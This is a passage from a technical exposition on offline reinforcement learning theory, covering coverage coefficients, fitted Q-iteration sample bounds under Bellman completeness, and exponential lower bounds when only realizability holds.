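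A tree has exponentially many states, so one might hope that passive data are sufficient in smaller environments. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that they are not. In their setting someone must fix a behaviour policy before knowing anything about the environment, for instance so that a hospital can approve it. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the number of episodes needed is at least of order

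$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

even for the best such policy. Their hard case is a version of the combination lock. Picture 20 states in a row and one dead state. The right action moves one place along the row, the wrong one leads to the dead state for good, and the only reward is for the right action in the last state. There are just 21 states. A policy that picks actions by coin flip opens the lock once in about a million episodes.

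In the lock, unlike the tree, only two states are reachable at each step, so sampling the four possible state-action pairs equally gives $C_{\mathrm{all}}=4$. A simulator that can start from any state could supply that distribution, and Xiao and colleagues note that the number of samples required is then only polynomial. Passive collection needs many more samples because no policy chosen without knowing the combination gets far enough along the row.

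The exponential lower bound for discounted problems still holds, with $d$ in place of $S$, when the learner has features in which every policy's state value is linear. Choosing actions uniformly is the best behaviour policy to commit to in advance. A policy that favours one action in each state can produce a much better or much worse log, depending on whether it favours the good actions. Suppose it takes the favoured action with probability 0.9. In the worst case, the lock needs the rare action every time, and the factor $2^{20}$ becomes $10^{20}$. If the lock needs the favoured action every time, $C_\pi$ is 8.2, as in the tree.

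### The case for asking only for one policy

Logs of competent behaviour are valuable because experienced drivers, doctors and chess players know something about their environments, and their actions produce data on the states and actions that good policies visit. The lower bounds of Chen and Jiang and of Xiao and colleagues apply when someone fixes the data collection without that knowledge. Theorems that assume only single-policy coverage can apply to logs from people who have it.

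All-policy coverage requires data that few people would want to collect. Golowich and Moitra observe that a driving dataset will contain little about the states that follow from driving off a cliff, and the same goes for treatments that every doctor knows to be harmful. In Che's example of Go, almost every position is reachable under some policy, so covering all policies means covering almost the whole game. Sampling all state-action pairs equally would satisfy the definition, but the coefficient would then grow with the number of states, a dependence that function approximation is meant to remove from the bounds.

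A log that mixes episodes from several policies covers $\pi$ as long as some of the episodes come from $\pi$. If that fraction is $\alpha$, then $\mu_h\ge\alpha d_h^\pi$ everywhere, so $C_\pi\le1/\alpha$. For example, if a good driver who follows $\pi$ recorded a tenth of the episodes in a driving log, then $C_\pi$ is at most 10, however the other drivers drive. The learner doesn't need to know which driver is the good one.

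Theorists earlier assumed all-policy coverage because algorithms such as fitted Q-iteration output the policy they estimate to be best. The analysis requires the data to cover that policy, but nobody knows in advance which one it will be, so theorists assumed that the data cover them all. *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian* (2022) recounts the later move to single-policy conditions. Pessimism, which ranks policies by a lower bound on their value, made that move possible.

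Xiao and colleagues have reservations about the practical argument. In the benchmarks they examined, the promising results almost always came from data collected by a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider collecting data this way unrealistic and worry that it steers research towards algorithms that exploit it. Their objection is strongest in a new environment, where there are no experts to record. It is weaker for driving, where competent people have already produced the data, but even those logs may not resemble an expert's actions with 10% random errors added.

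### What the guarantee leaves out

Under single-policy coverage the learner competes only with policies that the data cover. If $K$ collects the other factors in the bound, as before, the guarantee has the form

$$V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\ge\;V_1^{\pi}(s_1)-K\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi}{n}}$$

for a comparator $\pi$ of one's choice. The comparator that gives the strongest guarantee depends on the amount of data. Take $K=1$, an optimal policy with value 1 and coefficient 400, and a decent policy with value 0.95 and coefficient 4. With 10,000 samples, the optimal policy guarantees a value of only 0.80 and the decent one guarantees 0.93. With a million samples the figures are 0.98 and 0.948, and the optimal policy becomes the better comparator. If the data cover no good policy, the theorem promises nothing good.

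Che understates the aim under single-policy coverage by describing it as matching the behaviour policy. In the tree, the covered policy was eight times better. The data can even cover a policy that nobody ever followed for a whole episode. Suppose a process has one state, 200 steps and a reward of 1 for each right action, and the behaviour policy again chooses the right action 90% of the time. The chance of a flawless episode is below one in a billion, but $C_\pi$ for the flawless policy is still about 1.1. A learner that uses the state can piece that policy together from separate steps.

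Another drawback is that users usually cannot compute $C_\pi$, because it depends on $d_h^\pi$, which depends on the unknown transitions. The mean-feature coefficient has the same problem. Users can estimate the matrix $\Sigma_h$ from the log, but finding $\bar\phi_h^\pi$ means predicting where a policy would lead without running it, which is itself an offline evaluation problem. Of the measures above, users can check only the smallest eigenvalue directly, and when the features don't justify pooling, it doesn't show whether the data reach the states that matter. If the action probabilities were logged, the product of action ratios from importance sampling gives an upper bound on $C_\pi$. This bound is exact in the tree but, as before, far too large when there is only one state.

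Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating proxies for coverage, such as density ratios, before deploying a learned policy, and holding off on deployment if they look poor. This is a sensible precaution, but an estimated density ratio depends on its own assumptions and does not verify that the theorem's condition holds.

Finally, the coefficient for covering one policy can also grow exponentially with the horizon $H$. In the tree, it is 8.2 when the behaviour policy chooses the correct action 90% of the time over 20 steps. At the same accuracy, it is 194 over 50 steps and about 37,600 over 100 steps. When paths never merge, the coefficient stays constant only if the error rate per step shrinks like $1/H$.

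Skilled behaviour does not guarantee coverage of the optimal policy either. Suppose an agent can take a safe exit worth 0.9 or try the combination lock, now worth 1, and the behaviour policy always takes the exit. Its value is within 0.1 of optimal, but the log contains no data on the lock, so $C_\pi$ for the optimal policy is infinite. Xiao and colleagues prove more generally that even when the behaviour policy is within $2\varepsilon$ of optimal, getting within $\varepsilon$ can still take exponentially many episodes. Medical logs can have the same problem. If doctors follow a protocol that gives every patient with a given condition the same drug, the records cover the protocol perfectly but contain no evidence about how those patients would have done on another drug.

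## How many samples are enough under Bellman completeness when the data cover every policy?

For a finite class $\mathcal F$ of candidate functions, about $C_{\mathrm{all}}H^4\log|\mathcal F|/\varepsilon^2$ samples per step are enough. If the class is linear in $d$ features, $d$ replaces $\log|\mathcal F|$. Fitted Q-iteration achieves both bounds. The proof is short and uses all-policy coverage only once, to bound the errors along the learned policy's trajectories.

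### One regression per step

Suppose that for each step $h$ the dataset holds $n$ transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$, with the pairs $(s_i,a_i)$ drawn from $\mu_h$. Fitted Q-iteration sets $\hat f_{H+1}=0$ and then, for $h=H,H-1,\dots,1$, solves

$$\hat f_h=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal F_h}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-r_i-\max_{a'}\hat f_{h+1}(s_i',a')\Big)^2.$$

The algorithm returns the greedy policy $\hat\pi$, which at step $h$ picks the action with the largest $\hat f_h(s,a)$. Tkachuk and colleagues note that individual transitions are enough for this, without full trajectories.

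Under Bellman completeness, the mean of the regression target, $\mathcal T_h\hat f_{h+1}$, lies in $\mathcal F_h$ for every $\hat f_{h+1}\in\mathcal F_{h+1}$. The guarantee has to cover the whole class because $\hat f_{h+1}$ depends on random data and could be almost any function in it.

In state aggregation, for example, the learner sorts states into groups and gives all states in a group the same value for each action. Chen and Jiang prove that the resulting class of value functions is complete exactly when, for every action, all states in a group have the same reward and the same probability of moving into each group, so it is not enough for them to have the same optimal values.

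To bound the error of one regression, write $g^*=\mathcal T_h\hat f_{h+1}$ for the true regression function and $y$ for the target, and compare a candidate $g$ with $g^*$ through their difference in squared loss on one sample:

$$(g-y)^2-(g^*-y)^2=(g-g^*)(g+g^*-2y).$$

The mean of this difference is $\mathbb E_{\mu_h}[(g-g^*)^2]$, which is the error to control. Since all values lie between 0 and $H$, its variance is at most $4H^2$ times its mean. So for candidates close to $g^*$ the loss difference barely fluctuates. Bernstein's inequality, a concentration bound that takes the variance into account, then gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant,

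$$\mathbb E_{\mu_h}\big[(\hat f_h-\mathcal T_h\hat f_{h+1})^2\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{H^2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The logarithm appears because many candidates are compared on the same data. The probability that any one bad candidate looks good on the data shrinks exponentially in $n$, and the probability that at least one of $|\mathcal F|$ does is at most $|\mathcal F|$ times larger. A sample size proportional to $\log|\mathcal F|$ offsets that factor. If the same trajectories supply the data for every step, the bound must also hold for every possible $\hat f_{h+1}$, which squares the number of cases but only doubles the logarithm.

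A linear class contains infinitely many functions, but each is within $\eta$ of some function in a grid of roughly $(1/\eta)^d$. The logarithm of the grid's size is $d\log(1/\eta)$, which explains the factor $d$.

### From regression errors to a worse policy

Let $e_h=\hat f_h-\mathcal T_h\hat f_{h+1}$ be the error of the regression at step $h$, and let $\hat V_h(s)=\max_a\hat f_h(s,a)$. The learned policy takes the maximizing action, so its estimated and true values satisfy

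$$\hat V_h(s)-V_h^{\hat\pi}(s)=e_h(s,\hat\pi(s))+\mathbb E\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')-V_{h+1}^{\hat\pi}(s')\big],$$

where the reward has cancelled and $s'$ is the next state under $\hat\pi$. Substituting the same identity for step $h+1$, then $h+2$ and so on, shows that $\hat\pi$ is overrated by exactly $\sum_h\mathbb E_{d_h^{\hat\pi}}[e_h]$. For the optimal policy the calculation is the same except that $\hat V_h(s)\ge\hat f_h(s,\pi^*(s))$, so it produces an inequality. Adding the two gives

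$$V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^{\pi^*}}[-e_h]\;+\;\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{d_h^{\hat\pi}}[e_h].$$

Each regression error appears once per policy, with weight one. Jamieson proves a simpler version, that the loss is at most twice the sum over steps $h$ of the largest error $\sup_{(s,a)}|e_h(s,a)|$. Jiang and Xie use average errors instead, which suits large state spaces better because regression controls only average errors there.

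This inequality holds for any sequence of functions, whether or not the class is complete. In the earlier two-state example, the error grew by a fifth at every step because the regression errors at the two states, $-0.8w$ and $0.4w$, were proportional to the weight $w$ of the function being backed up. The errors still added, but each was larger than the one before. Under completeness, $e_h$ contains only sampling noise, and the bound on it is the same however wrong $\hat f_{h+1}$ is.

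What remains is to move from errors on the data to errors on the paths of $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. For any policy $\pi$, the density-ratio inequality of the previous section gives

$$\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}|e_h|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}[e_h^2]}\;\le\;\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{all}}\,\mathbb E_{\mu_h}[e_h^2]}.$$

The coefficient applies to squared errors, so the bound on the loss contains only its square root. If every regression has a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the data and $C_{\mathrm{all}}=4$, the average error along any policy's path is at most 0.02 per step. Over 20 steps and two policies, the loss is at most 0.8, out of a possible return of 20.

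Putting in the regression bound for all $2H$ terms, and ignoring a $\log H$, gives

$$V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\lesssim\;H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{all}}\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\;\approx\;\frac{C_{\mathrm{all}}H^4\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough. One factor of $H$ in the error comes from the range of the regression targets and the other from the number of regressions. Here $n$ counts transitions per step, the number that $n$ trajectories would supply.

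For linear classes, Jamieson states an error of order $\sqrt{dH^4C/n}$, which has the same form as the bound above but defines $C$ as the largest value, over policies and steps, of $\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}[\phi_h^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}\phi_h]$. This $C$ lies between the relative condition number and $d$ times it. If the data come from a policy and $\Sigma_h$ is invertible, that policy's own value is exactly $d$, so $C\ge d$ and the implied sample size is at least of order $d^2H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Converting the squared error directly, as above, avoids the possible extra factor of $d$. Jamieson gives the largest density ratio as the tabular analogue of $C$, but with indicator features the formula yields the sum of the ratios.

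A learner with a simulator does not need a coverage coefficient, because it can choose its queries so that $\phi_h^\top\Sigma_h^{-1}\phi_h\le d$ at every state-action pair. Jamieson shows that about $d^2H^5/\varepsilon^2$ queries in total are then enough.

### The theorem of Chen and Jiang

The standard reference for this setting is a theorem of Chen and Jiang for discounted processes. Rewards lie in $[0,R_{\max}]$, and $V_{\max}=R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return. The dataset consists of $n$ independent transitions from a single distribution $\mu$. The class $\mathcal F$ is finite, and its functions take values in $[0,V_{\max}]$. $C$ is the all-policy coefficient, computed against $\mu$ at every step.

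If $\mathcal F$ is Bellman complete, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the greedy policy of the $k$-th iterate satisfies, as $k\to\infty$,

$$v^*-v^{\pi_{f_k}}\le\varepsilon\,V_{\max}\qquad\text{when}\qquad n=O\!\left(\frac{C\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}\right).$$

The iterates need not converge, and may oscillate forever. The limit only removes the influence of the starting function, which fades like $\gamma^k$.

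In this theorem $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of $V_{\max}$, which is easy to overlook. Solving for the loss in units of return gives

$$v^*-v^{\pi_{f_k}}\;\lesssim\;\frac{V_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

which is $(1-\gamma)^{-3}\sqrt{C\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n}$ for rewards in $[0,1]$. That is one horizon factor more than in the finite-horizon bound. Chen and Jiang first bound the distance between $f_k$ and $Q^*$, which accumulates regression errors over the effective horizon and costs $1/(1-\gamma)$. They then bound the loss from acting greedily on a wrong value function at every step, which costs another $1/(1-\gamma)$. The range of the targets supplies the third.

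Bounding the policy loss directly in terms of Bellman errors, as in the finite-horizon proof, counts the accumulation of errors only once. Jiang and Xie sketch such an argument for a variant of fitted Q-iteration that looks for a single function consistent with its own Bellman backup. Substituting the regression bound gives an error of order $(1-\gamma)^{-2}\sqrt{C\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n}$.

Che's summary table misstates Chen and Jiang's error as $\tilde O(C\,n^{-1/2}(1-\gamma)^{-4})$. The factors $C$ and $(1-\gamma)^{-4}$ belong to the sample size, and an error bound needs their square roots. The correct error is $\tilde O(\sqrt C\,n^{-1/2}(1-\gamma)^{-2})$ as a fraction of $V_{\max}$, or $\tilde O(\sqrt C\,n^{-1/2}(1-\gamma)^{-3})$ measured in return with rewards in $[0,1]$. With $C=100$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the table's expression is $10^6/\sqrt n$, while the correct error in return is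 $10^4/\sqrt n$. A sample size calculated from the table would therefore be 10,000 times too large.

| Bound, for rewards in $[0,1]$ | Error, without logarithms | Samples for error $\varepsilon$ in return |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon, fitted Q-iteration | $H^2\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{all}}/n}$ | $C_{\mathrm{all}}H^4/\varepsilon^2$ per step |
| Discounted, Chen and Jiang | $(1-\gamma)^{-3}\sqrt{C/n}$ | $C(1-\gamma)^{-6}/\varepsilon^2$ transitions |
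| Discounted, direct argument of Jiang and Xie | $(1-\gamma)^{-2}\sqrt{C/n}$ | $C(1-\gamma)^{-4}/\varepsilon^2$ transitions |

### A second class of functions

Chen and Jiang prove the same bound for the self-consistent variant, with $|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|$ in place of $|\mathcal F|$, where $\mathcal G$ is a helper class. Minimizing the average of $(f(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a'))^2$ over $f$ is not a reliable way to find a self-consistent function, because the expectation of this average is the squared Bellman error plus the variance of $\gamma\max_{a'}f(s',a')$ over next states. Even with infinite data, the variance term penalizes functions for varying where the transitions are random. Chen and Jiang estimate the variance by the smallest squared loss that any $g\in\mathcal G$ achieves on the same targets, and subtract it. The bound requires $Q^*\in\mathcal F$, and $\mathcal G$ must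 contain the backup of every function in $\mathcal F$.

Because $\mathcal G$ can differ from $\mathcal F$, a learner that can list the possible dynamics doesn't have to assume completeness. Suppose it has a finite list $\mathcal M$ of candidate processes that includes the true one. It can take $\mathcal F$ to be their optimal value functions and $\mathcal G$ to be the backups of those functions under every candidate. Realizability and completeness then both hold. $\mathcal G$ has at most $|\mathcal M|^2$ members, so the theorem's sample size applies with $|\mathcal M|$ in place of $|\mathcal F|$, although the computation may be intractable.

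### What changed since the first bounds

Finite-sample guarantees for this family of algorithms are a decade older. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) assumed a simulator and introduced the inherent Bellman error, there called the inherent Bellman residual. *Learning near-optimal policies with Bellman-residual minimization based fitted policy iteration* (Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, 2008) replaced the simulator with a single trajectory from one behaviour policy.

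According to Chen and Jiang, both obtain an error that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, even when the class fits perfectly. Chen and Jiang get $n^{-1/2}$ from the variance argument above. Without that argument, one can bound the mean squared error of a regression only by order $H^2/\sqrt n$, whose square root shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring all other factors, an error of 1% of $V_{\max}$ takes $10^8$ samples at the $n^{-1/4}$ rate and $10^4$ at the $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

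The comparison makes the newer result look slightly better than it is, because the 2008 papers handle infinite function classes, while Chen and Jiang assume a finite class and independent transitions. Chen and Jiang also acknowledge that others had already proved similar fast rates for fitted Q-iteration, and that Munos and Szepesvári had discussed the possibility. The fast rate they present as new is for the self-consistent variant.

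Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, study actions that are whole curves, such as a map of radiation intensity for a tumour. Density ratios don't help convert error on the data into error under the policy here, because random curves have no probability density in the usual sense and the policy may choose curves unlike any in the log. They assume instead that the logged actions distinguish between the value functions the algorithm might fit, and that the policy picks smooth curves. An error $e$ on the data then becomes an error of order $e^\vartheta$ under the policy, for some $\vartheta\le1$. In their two-state example $\vartheta=8/9$, and the loss shrinks like $n^{-2/9}$, where $n$ is the number of transitions. Reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $\varepsilon^{-4.5}$ transitions, which is polynomial but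 much worse than $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

### When completeness holds only approximately

Suppose the inherent Bellman error is $\mathcal I$ instead of zero. Some function in the class then lies within $\mathcal I$ of each backup everywhere, so the best least-squares fit is within $\mathcal I$ of it in root mean square on the data. Each regression now has a bias of at most $\mathcal I$ on top of its noise. Both go through the same sum and the same change of measure:

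$$V_1^*(s_1)-V_1^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\;\lesssim\;H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{all}}}\,\left(\mathcal I+H\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The loss bound grows linearly in the inherent Bellman error $\mathcal I$, and extra data reduce only the noise. In the earlier numerical case, with $H=20$ and $C_{\mathrm{all}}=4$, an error of $\mathcal I=0.01$ can lower the return by up to 0.8 even with infinite data, and $\mathcal I=0.005$ can lower it by up to 0.4.

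Chen and Jiang's version of this bound contains the term $2\sqrt{C\epsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}}/(1-\gamma)^2$. They define $\epsilon_{\mathcal F,\mathcal F}$ as a mean squared distance, so the term is linear in the root-mean-square distance. Under single-policy coverage, Golowich and Moitra find a dependence on the square root of the distance itself. Chen and Jiang's bound also has a term that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. It is the geometric mean of the bias and noise terms, so it never exceeds the larger of them.

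A linear dependence on $\mathcal I$ is useful only when $\mathcal I$ is small compared with the returns. In the two-state example with the growing error, $\mathcal I$ is half the largest value the functions may take, so the bound is larger than any possible loss, as it has to be.

### Greedy learning from partial data

The proof uses coverage twice, once along the path of $\pi^*$ and once along the path of $\hat\pi$. It needs the all-policy coefficient for the second use because the algorithm chooses $\hat\pi$ only after seeing the dataset.

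A two-step process shows the failure. In the first state, "exit" gives reward 0.8 and leads to a final state with value 0, while "enter" gives no reward and leads to state $v$. At $v$, action $c$ gives reward 0.5 and action $b$ gives 0. The behaviour policy exits half the time, and at $v$ it always chooses $c$. The optimal policy exits, and its coefficient is only 2. The class contains all functions of state and action, so it is complete.

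No sample contains $b$, so every value for it fits the data equally well. Suppose the regression returns 1. The backup takes the larger of 0.5 and 1, so "enter" appears to be worth 1 and beats "exit" at 0.8. The learned policy enters, picks $b$ and earns 0 instead of 0.8. No amount of further data from the same behaviour policy would help. The estimates for "exit" and $c$ were exactly right, but the wrong estimate for $b$ changed the decision a step earlier. Che calls this overestimated extrapolation.

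A default value of 0 for unseen actions would have prevented this failure, but it doesn't help with actions that are rare and have noisy rewards. Suppose a single decision has 21 actions, one of which always gives a reward of 0.5 and accounts for nearly all of the data. Each of the other 20 appears once and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0. With probability $1-0.9^{20}$, about 88%, at least one of them gives 1 in its only sample. The greedy learner then picks such an action and expects a reward of 1, although the true mean is 0.1. The density ratio for a rare action is about $n$, so $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{all}}/n}$ is about 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The data were still sufficient for a good decision, because the action with reward 0.5 had almost $n$ samples.

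## Why is it not enough that every policy's value function is realizable?

Without Bellman completeness, the regressions in fitted Q-iteration can fail to fit their targets no matter how much data they use, even if the function class contains every policy's value function. Several lower bounds since 2020 show that, in general, no other algorithm avoids this problem.

### An error that more data leave in place

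Suppose we evaluate one policy $\pi$ with a linear class that contains $Q^\pi$, and the estimate for step $h+1$ is off by a function $e$. The mean of the regression target at step $h$ is then $Q_h^\pi+\mathcal Pe$, where $\mathcal Pe$ averages $e$ over the next state and the action $\pi$ takes there. With unlimited data, least squares returns the closest function in the class, and its error is $\Pi\mathcal Pe$, where $\Pi$ is the projection onto the class. If $\mathcal Pe$ lies in the class, the new error is $\mathcal Pe$ itself, which is an average of old errors and so can't exceed the largest of them. Otherwise, the projection can make the new error larger than the largest old error.

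The earlier example, in which states with features 1 and 2 both lead to the second state, behaves this way. More data shrinks the error that enters at the last step, but that error still grows by a fifth per step. Offsetting 50 steps of growth takes about 83 million times as much data.

The variant that searches for a self-consistent function has the same weakness. For a linear class and infinite data, its loss is the mean squared distance between $f$ and $\Pi\mathcal T^\pi f$. In a discounted version of the example, projecting the backup turns weight $w$ into $\tfrac65\gamma w$. At $\gamma=\tfrac56$ this equals $w$, so every weight has zero loss, although only $w=0$ is correct. This happens despite good coverage, since half the data come from each state and the concentrability coefficient is at most 2.

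A different algorithm would easily solve this example, because the transitions are deterministic and the learner can check the Bellman equation at each state. The example therefore doesn't prove a lower bound, which must hold for every algorithm.

### Good feature coverage and (d/2)^H samples

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that evaluating a policy can take on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples even when every policy's value function is realizable. This holds even with the best possible feature coverage, where the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is $1/d$ at every step.

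Write $k=d/2$. At each step their process has $k$ ordinary states and one special state, with two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Action $a_1$ always leads to the next step's special state. Action $a_2$ leads from an ordinary state to its namesake at the next step, and from the special state to the next special one. Each ordinary state-action pair has a unit feature vector of its own. Call the vectors for $a_1$ at the $k$ ordinary states $e_1,\dots,e_k$. The special state has the feature

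$$\frac{1}{\sqrt k}\,(e_1+\dots+e_k)$$

for both actions. The data contain all ordinary pairs equally often and never contain the special state. Episodes start in the special state, so every policy stays in special states to the end.

If taking $a_1$ has value $v$ at every ordinary state, then by linearity the special state has value $k\cdot v/\sqrt k=\sqrt k\,v$. One step earlier, $a_1$ leads from every ordinary state to that special state with no reward, so taking $a_1$ at those earlier states also has value $\sqrt k\,v$. Values therefore grow by a factor of $\sqrt k$ with each step backwards. Rewards in the special states, which never appear in the data, make this consistent. At the last step, the ordinary states give a random reward of $+1$ or $-1$ with mean $r_0$, so the value at the start of the episode is $r_0k^{H/2}$.

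The starting state has value 0 if $r_0=0$ and value 1 if $r_0=k^{-H/2}$, but the data in the two cases differ only in the mean of a $\pm1$ reward at the last step. Distinguishing the nonzero mean from 0 takes about $1/r_0^2=k^H$ samples. With $d=8$ and $H=20$, the process has only 100 states, but the nonzero $r_0$ is about $10^{-6}$, so the learner needs about $10^{12}$ samples.

The amplification is easy to see in fitted Q-evaluation, the single-policy version of fitted Q-iteration. If its estimates for $a_1$ at the ordinary states are all too high by 0.01, its estimate for the special state is too high by $0.01\sqrt k$, and one step earlier every estimate for $a_1$ is too high by that same amount. Wang and colleagues point out that the final estimate is correct on average over datasets, but its variance grows exponentially.

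The same bound holds for finding a good policy. If the agent can either take an exit worth 0.5 or enter this process, choosing well requires knowing whether the process is worth 0 or 1.

Concentrability does not hold in the construction behind this bound. The policy spends the whole episode in states with no data, so $C_\pi$ is infinite, while the relative condition number $\kappa_\pi$ is at most $d$. Guarantees in terms of $\kappa_\pi$ therefore need a stronger representation condition than all-policy realizability. Completeness also fails in this construction. For example, with $k=4$ and $r_0=0$, the function with weight 1 on $e_1$ and 0 elsewhere has a backup of $\tfrac12$ for $a_1$ at every ordinary state and $\tfrac12$ at the special state, where linearity would require 1.

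### Exact data do not help either

Noise is what makes that construction hard, since exact rewards would reveal $r_0$ immediately. *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020) shows that in discounted problems even infinite data may not be enough. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as showing that the optimal policy can be unidentifiable even with feature coverage, in a process with only two states.

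A two-state example shows the problem for policy evaluation. State $A$ has feature $\gamma$ and leads to state $B$ with zero reward. State $B$ has feature 1 and returns to itself forever, with reward $(1-\gamma)v$ at each step. The values of $A$ and $B$ are $\gamma v$ and $v$, so a linear function with weight $v$ represents them exactly. If all the data come from $A$, the feature covariance is $\gamma^2$, or 0.81 for $\gamma=0.9$, and the largest possible value is 1. But the learner sees only zero rewards and moves to $B$. The Bellman equation at $A$ is $\gamma v=0+\gamma v$, which holds for every $v$, so the data cannot determine $v$.

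Choosing the data better does not always solve the problem. In a process with 100 states and two actions, sampling all 200 state-action pairs equally would be enough. But Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, considers data chosen by an oracle that knows every process in the problem class but not which one is real. The oracle selects the pairs in advance, and the learner then sees the exact reward and transition probabilities at each. In some discounted problems, the learner still needs about $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$ pairs, which is $10^{20}$ for $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=10$. This holds even if every policy's value is linear, provided the oracle names the pairs directly instead of collecting them by running policies.

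In Zanette's hard problems, the information the learner needs is in an unknown and exponentially small region of feature space. A learner that can adapt its queries finds this region easily. The hardness result depends on the infinite horizon. With a finite horizon of $H$ steps and a linear class, $dH$ exact observations suffice, because the learner can solve the last step first and work backwards.

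Foster and colleagues note that no data distribution can satisfy concentrability for Zanette's processes. They explain that all the constructions so far had to give up concentrability because they use deterministic transitions, for which realizability and concentrability together are enough. Direct minimization of the squared Bellman error works in this case because the variance over next states, which can otherwise make it fail, is zero. A lower bound that satisfies concentrability therefore needs random transitions.

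### How data on unreachable states mislead

Chen and Jiang conjectured that concentrability and realizability together are not sufficient. Foster and colleagues proved this, even when every policy's value function is realizable, $C_{\mathrm{all}}\le16$, there are two actions, and the function class contains two functions. Any algorithm with fewer than about $S^{1/3}$ samples, where $S$ is the number of states, loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return on some problem in the family they construct.

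The agent makes one decision that matters. It can go to a state $W$, which pays a known amount forever, or take a gamble that leads to a random state in a hidden subset of a large intermediate layer. From a state in the subset it moves on to $X$, which pays 1 per step forever, or to $Y$, which pays nothing. No policy reaches the other intermediate states. From those, the process moves to $Y$ or to a third final state, $Z$. The problems come in two versions:

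| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of $X$ from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of $Z$ from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step in $Z$ | 1/3 | 1 |
| Overall frequencies of $X$, $Y$, $Z$ after a random intermediate state | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Better first decision | $W$ | the gamble |

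The dataset samples all intermediate states equally, reachable or not. It also samples $W$, $X$ and $Y$, but never a transition out of $Z$, so the learner doesn't see the reward there. If the data contained only reachable states, the learner could estimate the chance of $X$ from a few dozen samples. But the share of reachable states in the data is unknown, and the overall frequencies are the same in both versions, so the learner can't determine that chance from them.

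The value functions don't help distinguish reachable intermediate states from unreachable ones, because the reward in $Z$ gives them all the same value. Two functions therefore cover every possible choice of subset, and they can also serve as the features of a linear class with $d=2$. The coefficient $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ doesn't reflect the problem because it includes only pairs that some policy reaches. Foster and colleagues call this over-coverage.

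The learner's one useful source of information is a state that appears both as the outcome of a sampled gamble and among the sampled intermediate states. The gamble shows that the state is reachable, which makes its sampled next state informative. A sixteenth of the $n$ samples are gambles and half are intermediate states, so the expected number of such matches is about $n^2/(32S)$. With a billion states and 10,000 samples, that is 0.003. The same formula implies that on the order of $\sqrt S$ samples would solve this family, so the number of samples required is between $S^{1/3}$ and $S^{1/2}$.

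The theorem is numerically weak for moderate $S$. The proof rules out success with up to $(S-5)^{1/3}/20$ samples, which is only 50 for a billion states. The theorem matters because the requirement grows with $S$. For the $10^{60{,}000}$ possible Atari frames mentioned earlier, even the cube root is $10^{20{,}000}$. An online learner would try the gamble repeatedly and average the returns, whatever the number of states.

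Bellman completeness is missing here. Leaving out the common factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, the backup of version 1's value function under version 2's transitions is $\tfrac12$ at reachable intermediate states and $\tfrac16$ at unreachable ones. A complete class would need a separate function for every possible subset, and the logarithm of their number is proportional to $S$. The positive result for fitted Q-iteration then also allows a sample size that grows with $S$, so the two theorems agree. (When the data cover only one policy, a 2026 lower bound limits what completeness can achieve.)

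To address the possible objection that the data include states no policy can visit, Foster and colleagues prove a second bound in which the data are a mixture of distributions that policies produce. The construction stacks many hidden subsets in layers, so that $Z$ is reachable but with exponentially small probability. The learner needs a sample size that is either polynomial in $S$ or exponential in the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon. The data are still individual transitions rather than full trajectories, and in this construction they come only from the start of the episode.

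### Complete trajectories, but only one realizable value function

Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy. The function class has two functions, including the value function of the policy being evaluated, and that policy's concentrability coefficient is of order $H^3$. Estimating the policy's value still requires a number of trajectories exponential in $H$.

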